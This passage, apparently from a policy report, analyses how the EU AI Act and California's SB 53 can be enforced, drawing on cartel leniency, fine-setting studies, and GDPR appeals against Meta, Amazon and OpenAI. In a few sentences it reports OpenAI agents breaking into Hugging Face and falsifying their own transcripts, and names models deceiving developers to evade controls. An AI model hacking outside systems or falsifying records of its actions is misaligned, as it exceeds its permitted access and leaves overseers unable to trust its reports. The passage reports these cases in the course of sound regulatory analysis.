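Inspections do not depend on a victim, but they take staff and usually some prior suspicion. The Commission often opens a cartel investigation with a dawn raid, an unannounced search of several firms on the same day. Zhou found that a raid sped up confessions in other markets where one of the same firms was also colluding, but not in the market under investigation. Among cartels with members in common, 78 of 176 leniency applications came within six months of a raid in a separate cartel. A raid can uncover violations the inspectors were not looking for because it makes firms revise their estimate of the risk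 of being caught.

The AI Office can search premises in cases about AI systems but not in cases about general-purpose models. In those cases, it starts by requesting information, so a developer that wants to conceal a violation has until the deadline to decide how to present it.

### Which breaches of the AI Act outsiders can see

Some duties in the AI Act are almost self-enforcing because anyone can check them. For example, a developer has to publish a summary of the content it used to train its model. Anyone can see if the summary is missing, but it is harder to tell whether it is accurate.

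| Duty | Who outside the company could notice a breach |
|---|---|
| Publish a summary of the training content | Anyone, if the summary is missing |
| Label AI-generated content | Users and researchers |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Those companies |
| Report serious incidents | The victims, if they can trace the harm to the model |
| Tell the Commission when training passes the Act's computing threshold | Possibly suppliers of chips and cloud computing |
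| Test the model for systemic risk | Nobody, unless the AI Office runs its own tests |
| Protect the model from theft | Nobody, until a theft comes to light |

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three channels the Commission has set up for outside information. Any person or organisation can complain about a suspected violation within the AI Office's exclusive remit. This channel suits the duties at the top of the table, which are visible to outsiders. A downstream provider, a company that builds a product on someone else's model, can complain that the developer falls short on documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. These companies have the technical knowledge to notice missing documents, but they may depend on the developer for prices and early access to new models, and so hesitate to report it.

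The third channel, the whistleblower tool, matters most for the duties at the bottom of the table. It lets people who work with a developer report violations securely and confidentially. But confidentiality protects them less if only five people knew about a skipped test, because the developer can guess who reported it.

Computing power is partly observable. Large training runs need chips, electricity and buildings, which leave traces, but the traces do not show what a company ran on the chips. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that public data do not confirm whether the internal OpenAI model behind one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 exceeded that threshold.

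### Checking a developer's own test results

In an open letter to EU leaders, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

A test result is harder to verify than a bank balance because it depends on how hard the tester tried. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. A developer that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 5%, while one that allows ten will report about 40%, and both reports will be honest. Better instructions, extra tools or more time to reason can change the figure just as much. The EU's Code of Practice expects developers to report results for a "fully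 elicited" model, meaning that testers have drawn out the best it can do. A regulator cannot tell from the final score alone whether they have.

The developer also chooses which tests to run, and may change the model between testing and release. It could pass on false records without knowing it. LawAI notes that some of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 falsified their own transcripts.

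The AI Office can get access to a model and repeat the tests. This works much better against some claims than others. If a developer says its model cannot help with a certain kind of attack, one successful demonstration disproves the claim. If the Office tries and fails, the claim may be true or the Office's testers may not be good enough. Even when the Office shows that a result was wrong, the Commission must also establish intent or negligence to impose a fine.

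The Office would not have to repeat every test. Suppose a developer reports 50 tests and has made up the results of five. If the Office reruns ten at random, it has a 69% chance of picking at least one of the false results, which is higher than any of the detection rates for cartels or fraud above. But reruns require the developer to keep the exact version of the model and the full test set-up, and the Office has to be able to tell an invented result from ordinary variation. Reruns also cannot reveal a test that the developer should have run but never reported.

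### What incident reports add

Incident reporting makes the developer the source of information. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty is most useful when no outsider knows what caused the incident.

LawAI finds a large gap in the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a model that breaks into another company's computers without damaging any equipment might not trigger the duty. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice both say that serious cybersecurity breaches count,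 but neither binds a court. It is also uncertain how far the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally.

Uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty leaves developers room to decide what to report. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but not about an earlier incident at RubyGems, a registry of software packages. LawAI suggests that this uncertainty may be part of the reason.

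California's definition is narrower still. Three of the four categories of incident in SB 53 require physical harm to have already occurred, so the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the developer judges that this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A report needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. The law gives the state's emergency office, which receives the reports, no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

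A company can comply with any duty to report what it knows by knowing less. LawAI observes that a California developer can limit what the state learns about its internal models by assessing their risks less thoroughly. It recommends that the law require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and define incidents by observable events, such as a model getting round its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. This would help because an observable event leaves records that an investigator or a whistleblower can point to later, while a risk judgement that nobody made leaves none.

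### Leniency without accomplices

Leniency depends on a violation having several offenders. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* extends the idea to other crimes that need more than one participant, such as corruption, or collusion between managers and auditors. It could also apply to a developer and an outside evaluator who agree to soften a safety report. But a developer that skips a test on its own has no accomplice who might confess first, so it has no reason to hurry to accept an offer of immunity.

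Employees could create the race to report instead, if they could earn a reward for reporting and the developer could get a reduced fine only by reporting before they did. Managers would then have to worry about their own staff in the way that cartel members worry about each other. In the worked example, a developer will confess if the reduced fine is below $140 million, its expected cost of staying silent. If whistleblower rewards raised the chance of detection from 50% to 90%, that threshold would rise to $251 million, so the AI Office could set a higher reduced fine and still expect the developer to confess.

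LawAI raises the possibility of a "safe harbor" that protects developers from sanctions for incidents they report, as in aviation. It also describes a softer version in which the AI Office would treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and would monitor rather than punish them. The Commission's experience with cartels suggests limiting this protection to reports that arrive before the Office has started to investigate. Otherwise developers can wait to see whether the Office investigates before they report, as most of the European leniency applicants did.

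Even a well-designed discount can leave a violation profitable, because a developer that confesses to skipping a test has already released its model early and keeps the customers it won. A cartel member that confesses, by contrast, loses the cartel's future profits. In the previous section's example, releasing a month ahead was worth $300 million, which is more than a fine low enough to bring in a confession, whether $140 million or $251 million. The AI Office would still learn about the missing test and could ask the developer to run it.

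## Whether larger fines deter more

Even an undiscounted fine can be smaller than the gain from the violation. Economists have checked this mainly for price-fixing cartels, because they can estimate a cartel's gain from its prices. Nobody has comparable figures for the gain from skipping safety tests.

### What a cartel gains

A cartel's gain is roughly its overcharge multiplied by its sales. The overcharge is the difference between the price customers paid and the price they would have paid without the cartel. Nobody observes that second price, so economists infer it from prices before or after the cartel, from a similar market without one, or from costs plus a normal profit. Each method can mislead. For example, firms sometimes form a cartel to end a price war, in which case a comparison with earlier prices overstates the overcharge. If prices stay high for a while after the cartel ends,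 a comparison with later prices understates it.

*Does Crime Pay?* (Connor and Lande, 2019) draws on 1,705 overcharge estimates for cartels since 1700. The median cartel raised prices by 23%, but the mean increase was about 49% because a few cartels raised them far more. *Cartel Overcharges and the Deterrent Effect of EU Competition Law* (Smuda, 2014) uses 191 estimates for Europe and finds a median of 18.37% and a mean of 20.70%. Smuda's figures are percentages of the selling price, while Connor and Lande's are percentages of the price without the cartel. A 23% increase makes up 18.7% of the final price, so the two medians nearly agree.

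### How the Commission sets a cartel fine

To set an antitrust fine under its 2006 guidelines, the European Commission takes up to 30% of the firm's yearly European sales of the product concerned and multiplies that by the number of years the firm took part in the infringement. For cartels, it adds 15% to 25% of one year's sales regardless of duration, to deter firms from joining even briefly. It then adjusts the total for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, caps it at 10% of the firm's worldwide turnover in the preceding year, and finally applies any leniency reduction.

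Suppose a firm sells €500 million of the product a year and belongs to a cartel for eight years. The Commission often uses a share of between 15% and 20%, and at 17% the fine is €765 million. With Smuda's median overcharge, the firm gains €735 million. Leaving aside legal costs and claims from customers, a firm certain to be fined would roughly break even, so any real chance of avoiding the fine would make the cartel profitable. If the firm's worldwide turnover were €5 billion, the 10% cap would cut the fine to €500 million, well below the gain.

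### The dispute over whether cartel fines are too low

In *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, Combe and Monnier compared fines with estimated gains in 64 European Commission decisions from 1975 to 2009. They judged the fines moderate overall, whatever the probability of detection. In an earlier version of his study, from 2012, Smuda found that the gain exceeded the expected punishment in 67% of cases, even using the highest probabilities of detection and the upper limits for penalties.

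Connor and Lande studied 75 cartels punished in the United States. They counted fines, settlements with customers and prison time, which they valued at $6 million a year. They assumed that the authorities detect and convict 25% to 30% of cartels, so the best penalty would be about three to four times the harm. Actual sanctions averaged 9% to 12% of that level using medians, and 16% to 21% using means. Without the adjustment for detection, sanctions were between roughly a third and 70% of the harm. On these figures, the average cartel would have made money even if conviction had been certain. Connor and Lande left out legal costs and reputational losses because they couldn't measure them, though they believe these are usually small.

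Allain, Boyer and colleagues (2011) disagree with Combe and Monnier's conclusion in *The Myth of Overenforcement*. In *The Determination of Optimal Fines in Cartel Cases: The Myth of Underdeterrence*, they find that a clear majority of the Commission's recent fines were large enough to deter, once the analysis allows for how cartel members compete over time.

Whether a fine is large enough to deter depends on how one uses the 15% chance of detection from the older cartel studies. VoxEU's *Do European fines deter price fixing?* gives the usual calculation, in which the fine must be 6.7 times as large as it would need to be if detection were certain. For the firm in the example, that is €4.9 billion, more than six times the actual fine of €765 million. But 15% is a yearly chance, as VoxEU also notes. In García-Verdugo and colleagues' yearly model, a fine of €612 million would deter this firm,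 which gains €92 million a year, so the actual fine is more than enough. At Harrington and Wei's lower figure of 6%, the fine would have to be €1.5 billion, about twice the actual one.

The yearly model better fits a firm that can leave the cartel at any time. However, the fine reaches €765 million only after eight years. After one year it would be €170 million, less than two years' illegal profit, so the threat is weakest when firms are deciding whether to start.

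Critics also argue that the overcharge estimates are too high. Many of the estimates come from lawsuits or studies of notorious cartels, and a few extreme values pull up the average. Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni, two of the economists on the Allain paper, later corrected for such biases and estimated an average overcharge of about 16%. That would reduce the gain in the example to about €550 million, and the fine would deter if the firm thought its chance of paying was above 72%. The lower estimate narrows the gap considerably, but closes it only if the authorities eventually catch most cartels.

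These calculations all compare fines with gains, but they don't show whether firms behaved differently when fines rose. The Commission's cartel fines went from about €0.3 billion in 1995–1999 to €3.5 billion in 2000–2004, yet Smuda found no change in overcharges over time. That is discouraging, though it covers only the cartels that still formed. To find evidence of cartels that were deterred, *Does enforcement deter cartels?* compares illegal cartels with legal ones from the past. If enforcement works, it should deter cartels with small overcharges, which aren't worth the risk, and restrain the most extreme overcharges. The illegal cartels did have fewer very low and very high overcharges. The paper calls this a first tentative confirmation of deterrence, but it tests enforcement as a whole and can't separate the effect of the size of fines from that of the chance of detection.

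### Firms that offend again

If a firm pays a fine and then breaks the same rule again, the fine was probably too small for that firm. Such firms are hard to identify because a firm can have several convictions without reoffending after a fine. For example, a chemical company might fix the prices of five products throughout the 1990s and then stop. If the authorities uncover one of these cartels a year from 2000, the company ends up with five convictions, even though it stopped before the first.

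Connor has counted hundreds of companies with more than one cartel case and considers repeat offending widespread. US Department of Justice officials Gregory Werden, Scott Hammond and Belinda Barnett replied in *Recidivism Eliminated* (2011) that only a firm that joins a new cartel after being punished should count as a repeat offender. They knew of no such firm among those convicted in the United States since 1999. Their definition is the right one for testing whether punishment deters the firms punished, but their count misses any new cartel that the authorities had not yet found.

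The definition also affects fines. The Commission can increase a fine by up to 100% for each earlier infringement. It added 60% to the glassmaker Saint-Gobain's fine for a car glass cartel, citing two earlier decisions. In 2014 an EU court held that only one of them counted and cut the fine from €880 million to €715 million.

Some banks have reoffended even by the stricter definition. In 2012 Switzerland's UBS agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to American, British and Swiss authorities for manipulating Libor, a benchmark interest rate. US prosecutors agreed not to prosecute the parent company if it avoided further misconduct. In 2015 the Department of Justice found that UBS had broken the agreement through misconduct in currency trading, and the bank pleaded guilty and paid another $203 million. Standard Chartered also settled twice, for $667 million in 2012 and $1.1 billion in 2019, mainly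 over dealings with countries under sanctions, but the 2019 criminal charge covered conduct from 2007 to 2011, before the first settlement.

Google is a mixed case. The Commission imposed four antitrust fines on it between 2017 and 2025:

- €2.42 billion in 2017, for favouring its own shopping service in search results
- €4.34 billion in 2018, for restrictions on makers of Android phones
- €1.49 billion in 2019, for restrictions on search advertising, which a court later annulled
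- €2.95 billion in 2025, for favouring its own advertising technology

The Commission said it increased the 2025 fine because Google had broken the rules before. All four practices began before the first fine, so the list does not show Google starting a new violation after a penalty. But according to the Commission, Google continued the advertising practices for eight years after its first fine. Even with the increase, the 2025 fine was about 1% of Alphabet's revenue for the previous year, a tenth of the legal maximum.

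### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook of misleading users about who could see their information. Facebook accepted an order banning such deception, which became final in 2012. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. In 2018 newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, and in July 2019 it announced a penalty of $5 billion, about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and almost 20 times the largest privacy penalty any authority had previously imposed.

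Facebook's shares rose 1.8% on the day news of its FTC settlement leaked, adding about $10 billion to the company's value. The share price already reflected most of the penalty, because Facebook had told investors in April to expect one of $3 billion to $5 billion. The rise suggests that investors had feared something worse, such as limits on how Facebook could use data. It doesn't prove that the penalty was trivial, as many commentators concluded. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, objecting that it left Facebook's business model largely intact and doubting that the penalty would deter the company.

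The FTC's $5 billion penalty against Facebook could not have deterred the conduct it punished, because the company's managers had no reason to expect a penalty anywhere near that size between 2012 and 2018. It could only have affected later conduct. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had also violated the new order that came with the settlement. Even if the allegation is true, it does not show how Meta would have behaved after a smaller penalty.

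### What a review of 265 studies found

Individual cases cannot show the average effect of fines. For *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) searched for every quantitative study of whether law and enforcement reduce corporate crime, and found 265 that were eligible. Some were experiments or surveys that asked managers what they would do in a hypothetical situation. Others compared official records of inspections, penalties and violations. The review combined results separately for each kind of measure and study design, so most of its averages are based on fewer than ten estimates.

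The table gives its average correlations for companies, from studies that compared firms at one point in time. A positive number means less crime.

| Measure | Estimates | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several kinds of measure together | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

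Only the combined measures had a statistically significant effect on firms, and they had one on individuals too. Simpson and colleagues suggest that a mix may work better because firms and managers have different reasons to comply. The table supports this only weakly, because the estimates for punitive sanctions and combined measures are close and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. A correlation of 0.114 also accounts for only about 1% of the variation between firms.

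The results for regulatory policy are inconsistent. Eight estimates that compared groups of companies showed a large and significant reduction in crime, but the 18 correlations in the table point slightly in the opposite direction. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) repeated the analysis with 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only strategy that had a significant effect on companies when used alone, and that effect was also inconsistent.

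These results do not show that fines fail. Regulators punish the firms that break the most rules, so a comparison at one point in time can link penalties to more crime even if each penalty reduces it. Errors can also overstate deterrence, since the review found that studies with weaker designs tended to report stronger effects. Its category of punitive sanctions mixes penalties of many kinds and sizes, so it provides little evidence on whether a €1 billion fine deters more than a €100 million one.

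### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can make behaviour worse. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six of them introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late pickups at those centres roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the day-care staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. This may not carry over to a large firm, which already treats many rules as costs and has lawyers to estimate them. The day-care fine was also tiny and never rose for repeat offenders. A regulator, unlike a seller setting a price, can order a firm to stop and fine it more the next time.

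Gneezy and Rustichini's other explanation applies better to AI regulation. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would refuse to take their child. They learned from the fine that the worst outcome was $3. AI developers are similarly uncertain before a regulator's first penalty. If the AI Office's first fine for a serious violation is small, other developers will lower their estimates of what a violation costs.

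### What a ceiling tells an AI developer

A percentage ceiling rises with a company's total revenue, but the gain from a violation depends on the product. Suppose two developers each earn $2 billion a year from a model they could not have released without breaking the AI Act. One sells only AI and has $50 billion in yearly revenue. The other also owns a search engine and a cloud business, and has $400 billion. Under the 3% ceiling, their maximum fines are $1.5 billion and $12 billion. The smaller company's earnings from the model would cover its maximum fine in nine months, while the larger company's would take six years. The ceiling is therefore a much weaker threat to the company that sells only AI. California's fixed maximum is negligible for both.

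A daily penalty follows the gain more closely because it grows while the violation continues. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*, the AI Office's daily penalties also apply to a firm that breaks a binding commitment. At the 5% ceiling, the company with $50 billion in revenue would pay up to $6.8 million a day while gaining $5.5 million a day from the model. The Office has already found the violation by that stage, so the chance of detection no longer reduces the threat. But this power does not extend to general-purpose models. Although Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount, it grants only the power to impose fines.

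The European Commission appears not to have published a method for calculating fines under the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out in detail how the Commission will run cases against model developers, but contains no formula for the fine. Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026) describes draft rules for cases about AI systems, which cover access to evidence, procedural safeguards and time limits.

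Article 101 of the EU AI Act is the only guide to how the European Commission should set fines for model developers. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, effective and dissuasive. The article does not mention the developer's gain, whereas Article 99, on AI systems, lists financial benefits among the factors that can raise a fine.

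The method the Commission chooses for calculating fines could matter more than the legal maximum. The Commission could adapt its cartel guidelines or borrow from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy authorities and published a method for GDPR fines in 2023. For an infringement of medium seriousness, that method starts at 10% to 20% of the legal maximum. Suppose the developer with $50 billion in revenue sells $5 billion of a model's services a year in the EU and breaks a rule for six months. The last column uses the odds and the five-year delay from the earlier worked example.

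| Method | Fine | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | $1.5 billion | $140 million |
| Cartel guidelines, at 17% of sales | $1.3 billion | $119 million |
| GDPR method, medium seriousness | $150 million to $300 million | $14 million to $28 million |

Under the cartel method, the fine would also reach the 3% ceiling of $1.5 billion after about nine months, and a longer violation would not increase it.

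Keeping the method for setting fines vague may help deterrence, since a developer that dislikes risk may fear the maximum. A published formula can also reveal that fines are low. US sentencing guidelines presume that a cartel raises prices by 10%, less than half of Connor and Lande's median estimate. Connor and Lande still favour a clear and fairly predictable system, because potential offenders cannot respond to a penalty they cannot estimate. Their argument is stronger for the AI Act than for cartels, because a company considering a cartel can at least study decades of Commission fines.

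## Fines that are overturned, delayed or never paid

The worked example assumed that a fine has a 60% chance of surviving appeal and being paid, and that the regulator receives the money five years after the violation. Ireland is a good place to check those assumptions because its Data Protection Commission supervises Meta, TikTok and many other technology companies and publishes the status of every fine. The commission's *Fines* table, last updated in April 2026, lists €4.04 billion in fines, of which the regulator has collected about €20 million.

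### Who has paid in Ireland

An Irish privacy fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it. If the firm accepts the decision, the regulator applies to the Circuit Court for confirmation, and the firm then has 28 days to pay. If the firm appeals, the regulator cannot collect anything until the appeal is over.

| Status in April 2026 | Number of fines | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 21 | €20.1 million |
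| Under appeal | 12 | €4,018 million |
| Not yet confirmed by a court | 2 | €0.1 million |

The regulator has collected 60% of its fines by number and 0.5% by value. Most of the organisations that paid are small or public, such as universities, councils, a credit union and a courier company. Only one of the twelve fines above €1 million has been paid, a €17 million fine on Meta that makes up 85% of the money collected. Meta and its subsidiaries are contesting another €2.83 billion, TikTok €875 million and LinkedIn €310 million.

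Firms sometimes appeal for reasons other than the size of the fine. Meta is appealing a €5.5 million fine against WhatsApp, less than a third of the one it paid, probably because the decision also rejected WhatsApp's legal basis for using some of its customers' data.

A pending fine may still be paid. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports that the regulator considers none of the fines uncollectable, and that many of them depend on a WhatsApp case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Because the large appeals are still open, the Irish table doesn't show how often large fines survive. It is more informative about delay. The regulator opened its inquiry into WhatsApp in December 2018 and fined the company €225 million in August 2021, but had received none of the money by April 2026. An estimate of five years from violation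 to payment therefore looks too short for a company of that size.

PPC Land (2026), an advertising news site, reports a consultancy's estimate that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018 has been annulled or is under challenge. The true share must be higher, because the consultancy counted only four pending appeals, worth €2.1 billion, while the Irish appeals alone come to 57% of the total.

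An appeal can also suspend an order to change a practice. In April 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China and ordered it to suspend the transfers. In November 2025 Ireland's High Court put that order on hold, with conditions, until the appeal ends. For now, TikTok has not paid the fine or had to stop the transfers.

### Amazon's €746 million

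Luxembourg's privacy regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021 over its personalised advertising. A lower court rejected Amazon's appeal in March 2025, but CNPD (2025) noted that its decision would stay suspended during any further appeal. Amazon appealed again, and on 12 March 2026 the Administrative Court annulled the fine, although it agreed with the regulator that Amazon had broken the GDPR.

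The court overturned the fine mainly because the CNPD had never assessed whether Amazon was negligent, according to PPC Land's (2026) analysis of the judgment. In two rulings of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority can impose a GDPR fine only if the firm acted intentionally or negligently. The CNPD had treated fault as one factor in the size of a fine. The rulings came more than two years after the CNPD's decision but still applied to it, because such rulings settle what the law has meant from the start.

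Negligence is not hard to establish, because a regulator need only show that the firm could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew it was breaking the rules. But the CNPD admitted at the hearing that it had never assessed whether Amazon was negligent. The Administrative Court refused to make that assessment in the CNPD's place, because Amazon would then have lost its right to contest the point in a lower court first.

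The judges found two other faults. After finding a violation, the CNPD had imposed a fine without considering whether a milder measure would be enough. In its final decision, it had also added a charge about users' right to object without giving Amazon a chance to respond.

The case has gone back to the regulator, the CNPD, which can fine Amazon again if it finds negligence and can justify a fine over other measures. It had not announced a new decision by late May 2026, when the law firm CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026) described the case as back with the CNPD. In its statement on the judgment, the CNPD (2026) stresses that Amazon had complied with its order before the hearing. This compliance is a real result, but a theory based on fines does not easily explain it, because a court had suspended the order in December 2021 and Amazon had paid nothing. Amazon may have expected to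 lose eventually, or other rulings on online advertising may have made its position harder to defend.

### OpenAI's €15 million

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI in November 2024, about a year and a half after temporarily banning ChatGPT. It accused the company of training its models without first identifying a legal basis, failing to report a data breach and having no system to check users' ages. In March 2026 Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the fine without ruling on any of these charges. The judge decided the case on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante had no jurisdiction.

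The dispute was about dates. OpenAI had no EU base, and so no lead regulator, when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The Garante began formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. Twenty days later, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment and so became its lead regulator. The Garante then sent the Irish regulator the part of the case about continuing violations and kept the part about violations it considered finished.

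The judge found no legal basis for splitting the case this way. The judgment follows a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the first regulator has already made its final decision. The Garante does not appear to have announced an appeal, which would go to Italy's Court of Cassation.

*Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), by Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, criticises the ruling. They doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there, and if Ireland can't, nobody can. About a dozen European authorities are separately investigating the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek set one up a month before the first fine, each authority would have to give up its pending case. Whether Ireland or another new lead regulator could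 finish those cases is unsettled. The Board's opinion assumes that it could, and a judgment from Rome does not bind courts elsewhere. Even so, a company in DeepSeek's position has good reason to consider opening an EU office.

Developers of general-purpose models cannot avoid fines this way under the AI Act, because only the Commission enforces the rules for those models, wherever the developer is based. Jurisdiction could still matter for AI systems, because the AI Office oversees some and national authorities oversee others. A company that builds a chatbot by heavily modifying another developer's model could dispute whether the AI Office or a national authority has the right to fine it.

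### Firms with little to seize in Europe

A fine can be upheld on every appeal and still go unpaid. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from photos on the public internet. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands demanded about €96 million from it, including €5.2 million for ignoring an earlier French order. Clearview has no office in the EU and appears to have paid none of this. Clearview called the Dutch fine unenforceable, and the Dutch regulator said it was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

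American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines, so a European regulator needs assets it can reach, such as a bank account, a building or money that European customers owe the firm. The largest AI developers have plenty of these. A foreign developer that only publishes a model for download may have none. The AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, who serves as a point of contact but need not hold any of the developer's assets. National courts in the EU will enforce a Commission fine, although that helps only if the developer has assets there. For a developer with none, losing access to European customers is the more serious threat, if it has enough of them for the loss to matter.

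### Paying first and appealing afterwards

Under the EU's Financial Regulation, a firm that appeals against a European Commission competition fine has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee for the fine and the interest. If the firm wins, the Commission refunds any payment with interest.

This rule applies to fines that EU institutions impose under the EU treaties, and nothing in it limits it to competition law. It should therefore cover fines under Article 101 of the AI Act, although no case has tested this. The European Commission's procedural regulation for those fines has no separate rule on payment during an appeal. Fines by national authorities depend on national law, which can be as strict as the EU rule. In 2025, the Tribunale di Roma suspended OpenAI's €15 million fine only on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount.

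How much a firm gains by appealing depends heavily on the payment rule. Suppose the developer in the worked example receives the maximum fine of $1.5 billion. An appeal would take five years and cost $20 million in legal fees. The developer can earn 10% a year on its money, and any interest owed between it and the Commission, in either direction, is 4% a year. A bank guarantee costs 1% of the fine a year. The table gives the total cost to the developer in today's money.

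| What the developer does | Cost if it has no chance of winning | Cost if it has a one in five chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pays without appealing | $1,500 million | $1,500 million |
| Appeals, with nothing due until the court rules and no interest | $951 million | $765 million |
| Appeals with a bank guarantee | $1,210 million | $983 million |
| Pays provisionally and appeals | $1,520 million | $1,293 million |

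If nothing is due until the court rules, the developer would always appeal, because even a hopeless appeal saves it $549 million. If it has to pay provisionally before the ruling, it gains nothing from delay, and a hopeless appeal only wastes legal fees. It may still contest most fines, since on these figures a 2% chance of winning is enough to justify going to court.

A bank guarantee does less than a cash payment. It protects the Commission if the developer goes bankrupt or moves its assets, but the developer still profits from a long case if it earns more on its money than it owes in interest. The Commission accepts either, so a developer with good investments will choose the guarantee. Alphabet has told its investors that it gave guarantees instead of cash for its EU antitrust fines. One of them, the 2018 Android fine, became final only on 2 July 2026, when the Court of Justice upheld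 it at €4.1 billion, according to the Italian legal bulletin *Diritto e nuove tecnologie* (2026).

Intel paid its fine and later got the money back. In 2009 the European Commission fined it €1.06 billion for rebates and payments that discouraged computer makers from using a rival's chips. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2014, but the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017, and the General Court annulled the fine in 2022 because the Commission had not properly shown that the rebates could harm competition. Intel then sued for €593 million in interest. In 2023 the Commission fined Intel €376 million for the part of the original case that the courts had left standing. The General Court cut that to about €237 million in December 2025, more than 16 years after the first fine and less than a quarter of its amount.

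### How an Article 101 fine could fail

Unlike the CNPD in 2021, the Commission knows it has to establish fault, because the first sentence of Article 101 requires it. If EU judges define negligence as they do under the GDPR, the Commission will have to show that the developer could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful. That is easy when a document is missing, but much harder when the developer ran a safety test that the AI Office considers too weak, because no court has yet ruled on how much testing the Act requires.

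The Commission can make negligence easier to prove by first telling the developer in writing what is wrong. A developer that then carries on can hardly claim it did not know. But conduct before the letter may go unpunished, and that may be most of the violation if the developer replaces its model every six months. The Code of Practice partly avoids this problem for the companies that signed it, since they have already accepted a detailed account of what compliance involves.

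A decision under the AI Act could also have the Amazon decision's other faults. Under Article 101, the Commission "may" impose a fine, so a developer can argue that binding commitments would have been enough. The Commission must also send the developer its preliminary findings before it decides, so a charge that appears only in the final decision would be open to the same objection as the charge about Amazon's users.

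If only the amount of a fine is wrong, the Court of Justice can set a new figure itself, which avoids the years that a fresh decision would take. It can also raise the fine, which in principle makes an appeal riskier. But the EU courts have rarely raised a competition fine, so a developer's lawyers would probably give the risk little weight.

### Time limits and access to the evidence

The Commission adopted its procedural rules for Article 101 on 20 July 2026, and according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), they took effect on 10 August 2026. The rules make it difficult for a developer to avoid a fine by delaying. The Commission has five years from the day the violation ends to impose a fine. The five years start again whenever the Commission requests information or access to the model, invites the developer to a structured dialogue, or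 opens a case, up to a limit of ten years in total. Time that a decision spends before the Court of Justice does not count.

If a developer corrects a violation in September 2027, the Commission would normally have until September 2032 to fine it. A request for documents in June 2031 would extend that deadline to June 2036, and further requests could extend it to September 2037, ten years after the correction. If the Commission imposes the fine in September 2033 and the court annuls it five years later for a procedural mistake, up to four of those ten years remain for a second attempt. A developer that wins on procedure may therefore only delay its fine, as Intel partly did. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

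The Commission proposed similar rules for AI systems in October 2026. Rijo reports that the draft has the same five-year and ten-year limits, and that the Commission planned to adopt it by the end of the year.

Firms need access to the Commission's file to answer the evidence against them, and courts can annul a fine if a firm was denied that access. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €997 million antitrust fine on the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had failed to keep proper records of meetings with other companies, which left Qualcomm without material it could have used in its defence.

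Under the Article 101 rules, a developer can ask for the file once it has received the preliminary findings. It gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not tell the developer what is in it. Neither the developer nor these outside specialists can see the Commission's internal documents.

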